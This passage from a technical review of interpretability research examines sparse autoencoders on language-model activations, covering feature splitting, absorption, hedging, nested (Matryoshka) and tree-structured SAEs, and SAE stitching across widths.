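where $e_i$ picks out neuron $i$. Each term is one neuron's contribution to the matrix. Parameter decomposition looks for other simple components that add up to the trained weights, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. A component can combine pieces of several neurons, so this method can find mechanisms that do not line up with neurons.

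Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites one such method, VPD, which found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, as a sign that MLP neurons are not in superposition. However, the number of components, unlike the number of neurons, could depend on how strongly the method favours using few of them.

Linsefors does expect superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP neurons of a single layer have three output directions for every dimension of the residual stream, while those of all layers together have 108.

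### What a list of neurons leaves out

The residual stream also contains the token's initial vector and everything that the attention blocks have added. An attention head takes vectors from other tokens, multiplies them by a fixed matrix $B$ and adds them up with varying weights. A neuron's direction $d_i$ can therefore reappear at another token as $Bd_i$, much like an echo feature. Qwen3-8B has 32 heads per layer, so its neurons produce about 248 million further directions even if we count only copies that pass through a single later head. That list is finite and the model's weights determine it, but it is far too long to be a useful dictionary. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs decompose the residual stream, so we can't infer from the finite number of neurons whether the SAEs' latents would ever stop splitting.

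Even within MLP blocks, a single concept may involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Arora and colleagues' circuits for singular and plural subjects also contain far more neurons than a person would want to list for one grammatical distinction. They suggest grouping neurons into clusters, but researchers would then have to decide how fine the clusters should be.

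A finite list of neurons can also represent many more concepts than it has entries, because combinations of neurons can represent concepts too. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 active neurons from 100. A few neurons can also trace out a circle, just as a few SAE latents can, so the neuron view is compatible with feature manifolds. But we could replace any neuron with two copies that each add half as much to the block's output. The output would stay exactly the same, and the dictionary would have one more entry.

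The designers of a model choose the number of neurons before training, just as a researcher chooses the width of an SAE. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons were broadly interpretable at every size. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that it happens in the network itself. So even if neurons are the right parts of a given model, their number may not match the number of concepts in its data.

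## Whether splitting comes from the network or from the training objective

When a larger image model has separate neurons for specific cars, the finer division is in the network itself. Splitting in an SAE is harder to interpret, because the network stays the same while the SAE gets wider. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the narrow latents are closer to the network's true features, which a small SAE merges. But the network might represent a specific thing as a sum of broad features. The narrow latents would then be composites, which an SAE learns because activating one latent in place of several lowers the sparsity penalty.

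### The price of a composite

Suppose a network represents music (the parent feature) and jazz (the child) with perpendicular unit vectors, $a_p$ and $a_c$. Each has strength 1 when active, so a jazz text produces $a_p + a_c$. As with "blue square", a single composite latent reproduces this exactly with an activity of 1.41, while separate latents need activities that sum to 2.

The composite takes up a latent that the SAE could have used for something else, such as a rare feature it doesn't represent. With the loss that Bricken and colleagues used and $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.90 on each input where it is active, while a latent for a composite of two features already represented lowers it by 0.056. A composite that is more than about 16 times as common as the missing feature therefore lowers the total loss more. A wide SAE could have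 many composites and still lack rare features.

Looking at the texts that activate a latent doesn't show which kind it is, because a latent for "music plus jazz" and a latent for jazz alone would both fire on jazz texts.

### Absorption

A broad latent can also survive with gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and showed why the penalty favours it. Let the parent latent keep the direction $a_p$, but give the child latent the direction $a_c + \delta a_p$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. On a jazz text, the parent latent now needs an activity of only $1 - \delta$, since

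$$(1-\delta)\,a_p + (a_c + \delta a_p) = a_p + a_c .$$

The activities sum to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the music latent does not activate on any jazz text. This calculation assumes the child's direction can grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

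Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) appeared only with another (the parent), the parent latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. When the parent's strength varied, absorption was partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent had an activity of 0.22 and the child latent 1.27, which is what the formula gives for $\delta = 0.78$. Absorption also occurred when the hierarchy wasn't strict. When 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent, the activities were 0.67 and 1.05, or a $\delta$ of about 0.33.

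They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a task with known answers. They tested the model on the first letters of words, using prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on the word's activation and compared it with the best-matching latent in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. None of the SAEs did as well as the classifiers.

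One SAE had a latent for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the classifier detected the S and the model could name it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active as the S latent usually is, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

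The composite explanation is clearly right in this case. The model represents the initial S of "short" and uses it, and the missing latent is a fault of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if none of the letter's own latents fired and one other latent had by far the largest effect, so they probably missed some cases. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

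They also found a harmless kind of splitting, in which one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Together the two latents worked well as a detector for the first letter, and the distinction between cases may be useful to the model.

Spelling is an unusually clear case because researchers know that every instance of "short" starts with S. For most features, they have no correct labels to show where a broad latent should have fired.

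### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, extends this argument from one example to any set of latents. The loss is the average over a dataset of

$$\|x - Wz - b\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

where the columns of $W$ have length one and the activities $z$ cannot be negative. Dorrell lets the activities take their best values on each input, instead of having an encoder compute them. At an optimum, no small change to the dictionary or the activities can lower the loss, and this restricts which latents can coexist.

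Dorrell's condition covers all latents together, but two are enough to see how it works. Let latents $d$ and $j$ have directions at an angle $\theta$, and make the following changes for some tiny $\varepsilon$:

1. Lower the activity of $d$ by $\varepsilon z_j$ on every input.
2. Add $\varepsilon w_d$ to the direction of $j$, so that the reconstruction stays the same. This lengthens the direction by a factor of about $1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta$. Shrink it back to length one and raise the activity of $j$ by the same factor.
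3. On inputs where $d$ was off, its activity may now be negative. Raise it on all inputs by $\varepsilon$ times the largest value of $z_j$ on those inputs, and adjust the offset $b$ to compensate.

The reconstruction error is unchanged, so only the average activity matters. Step 1 lowers it by $\varepsilon$ times the mean of $z_j$, while steps 2 and 3 raise it. The total falls, and the original dictionary was not optimal, unless

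$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\max\{z_j : z_d = 0\}}{\mathrm{mean}(z_j)} .$$

The reverse change gives a lower limit. Two latents violate it if they point in similar directions and are never both off. The full condition uses every input on which $d$ is off. Dividing each latent's activity by its mean gives one vector per input, and some weighted average of these vectors must equal the vector with entries $1 - \cos\theta_{dj}$ for all latents $j$.

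A strict hierarchy fails this test. If "labrador" is never active while "dog" is off, the right-hand side is zero, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have a latent for all dogs and a separate one for labradors, even if the network represents both. The three steps begin absorption by moving some of the "dog" direction into the "labrador" latent.

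Mutually exclusive categories easily satisfy the inequality. If "labrador" and "poodle" never occur together and each has a fixed strength on 1% of inputs, the right-hand side is 100 and the left-hand side is at most 2. Splitting replaces the hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, one for each breed. Absorption does the same, except that one of the categories is "any other dog", so Dorrell regards it as a form of splitting.

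Dorrell checked the condition on a GPT-2 Small SAE with 24,576 latents and an L1 penalty, using about 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text it was trained on. Among the roughly 3,700 latents active on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% brought in 8,800 latents and produced no violations.

But the test is lenient, because it uses the largest activity rather than a typical one. A latent that fires at a fixed strength on 0.5% of tokens will fire about 325 times in this sample. If the parent is off on just one of those tokens, the right-hand side is 200 and the pair passes. The result rules out strict hierarchies among these latents, but not nearly strict ones.

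The same SAE failed the check on text unlike its training data. One latent responded to foreign words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fired so widely that it was active every time a latent for "as" and "like" fired, which made the grammatical latent its child. The SAE also failed on German text, on computer code, and when Dorrell applied it to activations from some other layers. The absence of strict hierarchies thus depends on applying the SAE to data like its training data, as the theory predicts. But the SAE would also have passed on the original text if the network had no strict hierarchies at all, so the check gives little evidence about how GPT-2 represents dogs and labradors.

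### Where splitting would end

If there are enough latents, a single composite latent can replace every sum of latents. Suppose an input activates two latents with different directions. A new latent that points from $b$ straight at that input can produce the same reconstruction with less total activity, because a straight line is shorter than a path with a bend. Repeating this for every input leaves at most one active latent per input. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from $b$, though their distances from $b$ can differ. Inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$ need no latent, because the penalty would exceed the benefit.

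In this limit, the number of latents is the number of rays needed to reach every input further than $\lambda$ from $b$. Dorrell also gives a test for whether the limit has been reached. Another latent cannot lower the loss if

$$\max_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2 \le \lambda ,$$

so that no input has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda$. A locally optimal dictionary that passes this test is the best possible at any width.

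This test is a poor way to count a network's features, because an SAE passes it only when it never combines latents. At an optimum, the error has a component of exactly $\lambda$ along the direction of each active latent. If two latents with different directions are active, the error is therefore longer than $\lambda$, and the test fails. For perpendicular latents, the error has a length of at least $1.41\lambda$. Splitting therefore ends with a dictionary much like the trivial one that stores each activation as its own atom.

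Whether and where splitting stops has little to do with the number of atoms. In the example of three colours and three shapes, the data always come from the same six directions. If each colour and shape has a fixed strength, there are nine possible activations, and splitting stops at nine latents or fewer. If the strengths vary independently, almost every new coloured shape lies on a new ray, and splitting continues as long as there are more data.

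Even a single quantity can need more than one latent. Dorrell shows that when the data consist of one number per input and $\lambda$ is small, one latent is enough if the number is at its minimum on more than half the inputs. Otherwise, the best dictionary has two latents that point in opposite directions.

A trained SAE may never get close to this limit, because its encoder might be unable to turn on exactly one latent per input. The encoder turns on a latent when the activation's component along that latent's direction passes a threshold, so a strong activation will often turn on several latents with similar directions.

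### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues agree that many latents are composites, but they expect the composites to break up into atoms in a large enough SAE. They call the composites molecules. Their example is a family with a parent atom, "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat". What the SAE learns depends on how many latents it can spare for the family:

| Latents for the family | Directions learned | Is there a latent for all pets? |
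|---:|---|---|
| 1 | mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" | yes |
| 2 | "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" | no |
| 3 | "pet", "dog" and "cat" | yes |

The broad latent disappears in the second row because two composites describe the family better than "pet" together with one of the children would. It can reappear when there is room for all three atoms.

To look for molecules in real SAEs, Peng and colleagues expressed the latents of smaller SAEs as combinations of latents from their largest one. A latent at width 4,096 responded to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers, among other things, and the largest SAE had a separate latent for each. At width 2,048, a latent for words starting with "ap" was 0.84 times the largest SAE's "ap" direction plus 0.34 times its direction for "a", which is the composite predicted in the second row of the table. However,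 the method treats the largest SAE's latents as atoms, so it can't rule out that they are molecules themselves.

Molecules could also explain why related latents often have similar directions. In an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge close to others for Alcatraz and the Presidio. If these all contain an atom for San Francisco, their directions should move apart once that atom has its own latent. Peng and colleagues found such a change among their latents for two-letter prefixes starting with "a", whose median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. But the number of active latents also rose from 64 to 128 between these two SAEs, so width may not be the cause.

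The last row of the table also depends on the training objective. Under an L1 penalty, Dorrell's condition rules out a dictionary with separate latents for "pet", "dog" and "cat", however many latents are available. This problem doesn't arise for Peng and colleagues because they use TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Representing a dog with one latent instead of two helps a TopK SAE only if it needs the other latent for something else in the same input.

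Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in an SAE of this general type, trained on artificial data with $k = 2$. But their inputs had an average of 2.14 active features, based on the frequencies of the twelve features. The SAE therefore had slightly too few active latents to represent every active feature separately, and absorption compensated by letting one latent represent more than one feature.

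### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this shortage. Their simplest dataset had five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time, and the fifth tended to appear with each of the others. They started an SAE at the correct directions but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. During training, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the fifth. When the fifth feature instead tended to be absent while the others were active, those four latents each took on a negative component of it. Similarly, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature if the two rarely appear together.

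An example from their proof shows how this relates to absorption. One feature is active alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second feature on another 40%. If only one latent can be active per input ($k = 1$), latents with the correct directions give an average squared error of 0.4, while one latent for the first feature and another for the sum of both give zero error. In general, they prove that when $k$ is too small, an SAE with the correct directions is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

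The effect was large in a dataset with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With five active latents, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary, so a researcher who compared them by this measure would choose the wrong one. An SAE with 18 active latents also mixed features, but many of its latents stayed correct. Starting with too many active latents and reducing the number during training led to the correct features, whereas starting with too few caused lasting errors.

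Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right number of active latents for real models by measuring how much the latents' directions overlap. In their artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the correct number. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and SAEs near that point were also best at detecting labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. If these results hold for other models, some of the reported splitting could come from having too few active latents.

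There may be no single correct number of active latents, though. At 750 active latents in Gemma, some latents seemed to separate features better than at 200, while others seemed to mix them more. The best number also depends on the SAE's width. An SAE with only 25 latents for the 50 features did best with about 7.6 active, because it could represent only the more common features.

For molecules, the number of active latents may matter more than the SAE's width. Peng and colleagues report that their broad latent for the prefix "a" no longer deteriorated in SAEs of middle width when those SAEs had as many active latents as the largest SAE. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

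### Why atoms and endless splitting are compatible

Dorrell's limit is compatible with Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem because the two cover different inputs. Dorrell considers a finite dataset, where one active latent per input is enough because $N$ activations always lie on at most $N$ rays. Under the theorem, no dictionary of any size can use fewer active columns than there are active atoms. But the theorem requires exact reconstruction of the activations from every possible text, and it assumes that these are too varied for any finite set of rays to cover. A dictionary with one latent per training input would therefore make errors on new inputs.

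Those errors can be small if few atoms are active. For example, 100 directions spread evenly between two perpendicular atoms reproduce every combination of the two to within 1% of its length. But the number of directions needed grows quickly with the number of atoms. Covering every combination of just one set of eight perpendicular atoms to within 10% takes more than 250,000 directions. A real SAE has enough latents for common composites with fairly stable proportions, but not for one latent per input.

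The form of the penalty matters even with unlimited data. Suppose that "dog" can be arbitrarily weak compared with "labrador". Then absorption can't be exact, because on some inputs there is too little "dog" to remove. But moving a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the "dog" direction into the "labrador" latent still lowers the total loss under an L1 penalty. The penalty falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The inputs with too little "dog" make up a fraction of roughly $\varepsilon$, and their squared error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so the average error grows only as $\varepsilon^3$. An SAE with an L1 penalty would therefore distort a hierarchy of atoms even if the atoms exist.

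Bricken and colleagues first described splitting in SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Leask and colleagues also used SAEs with an L1 penalty to argue against canonical latents. Such SAEs would keep splitting even on data built from six atoms, so the splitting is not evidence against a finite dictionary. It is also only weak evidence for Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, because composites of a few broad features would look much like a cluster of narrow ones.

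Splitting shows that the inputs of a broad latent differ systematically. If all base64 activations lay on one ray, a second base64 latent would lower neither the error nor the penalty. The separate latents for letters and digits therefore reflect a real difference in the activations, and the network seems to use that difference, since the latents predict different next tokens. But "base64 digit" could be one feature or the sum of "base64" and "digit". To find out, researchers could remove the component that the base64 latents share and see whether the model stops treating the text as base64, much as Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent for "short".

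## What nested dictionaries show

If broad latents disappear because of the training objective, a different objective should bring them back. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using an SAE that contains several narrower SAEs, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself.

### Several dictionaries in one

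The experimenter puts the latents in a fixed order and chooses a list of widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the width of the whole SAE. The first $m$ latents form a prefix. If latent $i$ has direction $w_i$ and activity $f_i$, the prefix's reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}_m = b_d + f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_mw_m .$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}_{m_1}\|_2^2 + \|x - \hat{x}_{m_2}\|_2^2 + \dots + \|x - \hat{x}_{m_n}\|_2^2 ,$$

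plus a standard term that revives latents that have stopped firing. An ordinary SAE minimises only the last of these errors. All prefixes share one encoder, so a latent has the same activity in every prefix that contains it.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest prefix has a latent for music, and the latent for jazz comes later. The whole SAE can reconstruct a jazz text, $a_p + a_c$, exactly even if absorption stops the music latent from firing. But the smallest prefix lacks the jazz latent, so its squared error is 1 if the music latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ on each prefix, full absorption lowers the penalties by only about 0.16, so it now raises the total loss. A little absorption can remain, because moving a small fraction $\delta$ of the music direction into the jazz latent raises the error by $\delta^2$ but lowers the penalties in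 proportion to $\delta$.

The protection against absorption works only between latents at different levels. If the music and jazz latents enter at the same level, every prefix contains both or neither, and absorption carries no extra penalty. One remedy is to choose new prefix lengths at random during training, so that a boundary sometimes falls between any two latents.

### From a toy tree to Gemma

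Bussmann and colleagues first tested nested SAEs on 20 artificial features arranged in a tree, in which a feature could appear only if its parent did. Each feature had its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and the ordinary and nested SAEs each had 20 latents. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE stopped firing when a child feature was present, but those in the nested SAE, which used ten random prefixes per batch, stayed on. Each latent's direction in the nested SAE also closely matched one feature. This test made the nested SAE's task easier because its sparsity penalty adjusted automatically to the true average of 1.23 active features, which is unknown for a real model.

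The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still fired on the name.

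The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the most active latents across a batch of inputs, so the number active on one input varies around a chosen average. With an average of 40, the nested SAE compared as follows with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data:

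| | Ordinary SAE | Nested SAE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The first two rows use the first-letter test that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues devised. Nesting removed most of the measured absorption but worsened reconstruction by two percentage points. When more latents were active, replacing the model's activations with either SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about equally.

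Nesting also reduced the structure that latents share, but did not remove it. In a separate comparison at width 36,864, Bussmann and colleagues rebuilt each latent's direction from about four directions in a smaller dictionary. This captured 55% of the variance in the directions of ordinary latents and 42% for nested ones.

Nested SAEs also did better on tests that switch off a few latents to remove one concept while leaving others intact. These scores are weaker evidence, because a reference dictionary with exactly correct coefficients ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on such tests in an audit that Shi and colleagues cite. In models of board games, where researchers know which features to look for, nested SAEs had no advantage.

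Bussmann and colleagues also compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost all measures, nested SAEs improved or held steady as they grew, while other designs often got worse. Training a nested SAE took about 50% longer than training an ordinary one. These results suggest that widening an SAE doesn't have to damage its broad latents, but they don't identify a width beyond which there are no more features to find.

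Nesting slightly worsened reconstruction, and the inner dictionaries also explained less variance than ordinary SAEs trained separately at the same widths. If the best dictionary at each width were the best narrower one with more entries added, nesting would cause neither loss. The best narrow dictionary is therefore probably not a subset of the best wide one. This fits the view that features depend on resolution, but it also fits Peng and colleagues' view that narrow SAEs contain molecules as well as atoms.

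### What narrow dictionaries mix together

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces a separate fault of narrow SAEs to the reconstruction error. When an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it can lower this error by mixing some of one feature into the latent for the other.

Suppose 25% of texts are about music and a fifth of those are about jazz, with both features at strength 1. The SAE has a single latent, whose direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from the music direction towards the jazz direction. If we ignore the offsets and set the latent's activity to the projection of the activation onto that direction, the average squared error is

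$$0.3 - 0.2\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 .$$

A pure music latent ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees and the latent's jazz component is 0.24 times its music component. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent the mixing, because the mixed latent fires on the same texts as a pure one. When two features rarely occurred together, the latent for one had a negative component of the other.

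Hedging mixes child features into a parent latent, and it gets worse as an SAE gets narrower. A music latent with some jazz mixed in, for example, is a molecule in Peng and colleagues' sense. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which the parent latent fails to fire on its child features.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text without the new latents. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They subtracted the shift expected for random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far more severe at widths of 4,096 and below but still present at 65,536, the largest width they tested. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web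 pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

A nested SAE's smallest prefixes fall in the range where hedging is worst, so its broad latents may fire on the right texts but point in slightly wrong directions. Chanin and colleagues conclude that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, and propose multiplying each prefix's error by a weight $\beta_m$. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave almost exactly the right latents. A weight of zero led to absorption, and a very large weight led to hedging.

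On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next wider one. This weighting scored better than equal weights or no nesting on several tests, though higher weights on the inner levels did better on one test. They also show that a single weight can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature. Researchers can check the balance against known features in the toy model, but they have only benchmark scores for a language model.

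Shi and colleagues add that whether a mixed latent is an error depends on the chosen target. If the network itself merges two correlated features, a latent that merges them describes the network correctly.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Another approach changes how the SAE chooses its active latents. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that explains an activation one direction at a time:

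1. Start with the activation, minus an offset, as the remainder $r$.
2. Find the latent whose direction $w$ has the largest inner product with $r$.
3. Give that latent the activity $w \cdot r$ and subtract $(w \cdot r)\,w$ from $r$.
4. Repeat with the new remainder.

After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. The method therefore suits hierarchies in which parent and child directions are perpendicular, even if sibling directions, such as those for "dog" and "cat", overlap.

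Costa and colleagues tested the matching-pursuit SAE on 20 artificial features, consisting of 11 parents and nine children. Three of the parents had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents. A nested SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings directions that pointed away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the correct directions as long as siblings didn't overlap too much.

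Hedging could explain the nested SAE's error. Suppose a parent latent includes a small amount $\varepsilon$ of each child, so that its direction is roughly $a_p + \varepsilon(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)$. When the first child is present, the activation is $a_p + c_1$, and the first child's latent has to supply the difference:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c_1 - \varepsilon c_2 - \varepsilon c_3 .$$

Each child latent thus contains a negative amount of its siblings, which gives the siblings' latents negative inner products.

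Matching pursuit can also select a composite direction in place of the separate features it combines. On a jazz text, the music and jazz directions each have an inner product of 1 with the activation, while a composite direction halfway between them has 1.41. If the dictionary contains the composite, the algorithm selects it first and no residual remains. This may explain why matching pursuit showed much more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE when Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tested it on GPT-2 Small in *Tree SAE*, although it gave the best reconstruction of the four designs they compared. Costa and colleagues had worked mainly with vision models, and presented the method as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a generally better SAE.

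Cao and colleagues propose a stricter design, in which each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the latents up to each level must reconstruct the activation. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents that fire often or leave large errors. With about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small, these tree SAEs matched nested ones on absorption and splitting and reconstructed activations better, but more of their latents never fired.

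Their work also shows how easily researchers can mistake two latents for a parent and child. A common test is whether the supposed parent fires whenever the child does. One latent with no clear meaning passed as the parent of many others because it fired on about 20% of tokens. Another, for time words such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those words.

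Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a classifier to detect when the child latent fires, and require both latents' directions to be among the five that best match the classifier's direction. More pairs met both conditions in Tree SAEs than in the other designs. But Cao and colleagues designed the training objective to encourage such pairs, so a high score is weak evidence that GPT-2 organises its features this way.

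A tree also allows each latent only one parent, but a latent for jazz festivals could reasonably belong under both "music" and "events". Bussmann and colleagues linked latents across ordinary SAEs of different widths and found that some matched several parents. They kept only each latent's strongest match to make the diagram readable.

### Nested training at scale

Nested training, first tested in small experiments, is now used in one of the largest public collections of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs have between about 16,000 and one million latents, and the widest cover only selected layers. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* page that nested training helps "resolve flaws", but McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether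 it helps with feature splitting.

A later paper, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), suggests that broad latents in these SAEs can still depend on context. It tested 200 sequences that each added up to five compatible adjectives to a noun. Some of the noun's latents stopped firing as the description became more specific. If latents combined like independent parts, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The SAE may not be the cause, though, because the adjectives also change the activation that Gemma computes for the noun.

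### Who chooses the levels?

The Gemma 2 experiment is good evidence that an SAE can have latents for both "starts with S" and "short" and still reconstruct the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Wider ordinary SAEs lose broad latents, but this is weak evidence against atoms because good reconstruction doesn't require that loss. Peng and colleagues even expect very wide ordinary SAEs to recover such hierarchies without nesting.

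But a nested SAE would also find broad and narrow latents where no hierarchy exists. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a continuous ring. If a prefix had only four latents for the ring, each would have to cover a large patch, which might look like a season, and later latents would cover smaller patches. A researcher could then mistake the "winter" and "January" latents for a parent and child, although the network represents only a ring. As Shi and colleagues put it, nesting "supplies a hierarchy in advance". For most latents, unlike those for first letters, researchers have no independent check that the broad feature is real.

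Researchers also choose the prefix sizes. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest prefix has 128 latents in Chanin and colleagues' experiments, 2,048 in Bussmann and colleagues' and 4,096 in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with three, five and ten levels, whose smallest prefixes had 8,192, 2,048 and 384 latents. Relative to five levels, three gave better reconstruction but more absorption, while ten gave slightly less absorption but worse reconstruction and latents that were less interpretable. Random prefixes scored about the same as fixed ones.

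These comparisons used benchmark scores and didn't match individual latents across SAEs, and two SAEs can score equally well with different latents. No one appears to have tested whether different prefix lists produce the same broad latents. If atoms exist, a latent such as "starts with S" should reappear with any prefix list, even if it moves to another level. Researchers also choose the width of the largest prefix, and nothing in the loss indicates when the list of latents is complete.

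## Whether features survive when the dictionary is widened

A nested SAE keeps its broad latents because its training objective rewards this. Ordinary SAEs have no such reward, and benchmark scores don't show what happens to their individual latents as width increases. Two studies compared latents one by one across widths. Leask and colleagues concluded that no width gives a canonical dictionary, while Peng and colleagues found that most latents of a medium-sized SAE survive in every wider one.

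### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each latent, so researchers can add the term for a wide SAE's latent to a narrow SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrow SAE probably represented that information already, so adding the latent includes it twice.

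They applied this to their eight GPT-2 Small SAEs, which have between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified each latent in the wider SAE by the highest cosine similarity between its direction and that of any latent in the narrower SAE. In GPT-2, they called a latent "novel" if this similarity was below 0.7 and a "reconstruction latent" if it was higher. For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

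When the SAE's width doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 43% of the wider SAE's latents (657) were novel. One of them fires on "make sure". The closest latents in the narrow SAE, which respond to words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect", have similarities to it of 0.35 or less. Where the "make sure" latent fires, the narrow SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

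Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same project, report what happened when they added each of the 1,536 latents to the narrow SAE by itself:

| | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

The threshold correctly predicts whether the error rises or falls for 80% of latents. Most of its mistakes are reconstruction latents that lowered the error, which means they also added something new. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents did this. Judged by their effect on the error, 59% of the latents in the wider SAE carry new information.

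Adding all 657 novel latents at once lowered the error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs. To make up the rest, Leask and colleagues swapped groups of similar latents, which usually reduced the number of active latents. This let them move gradually from one SAE to the next in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

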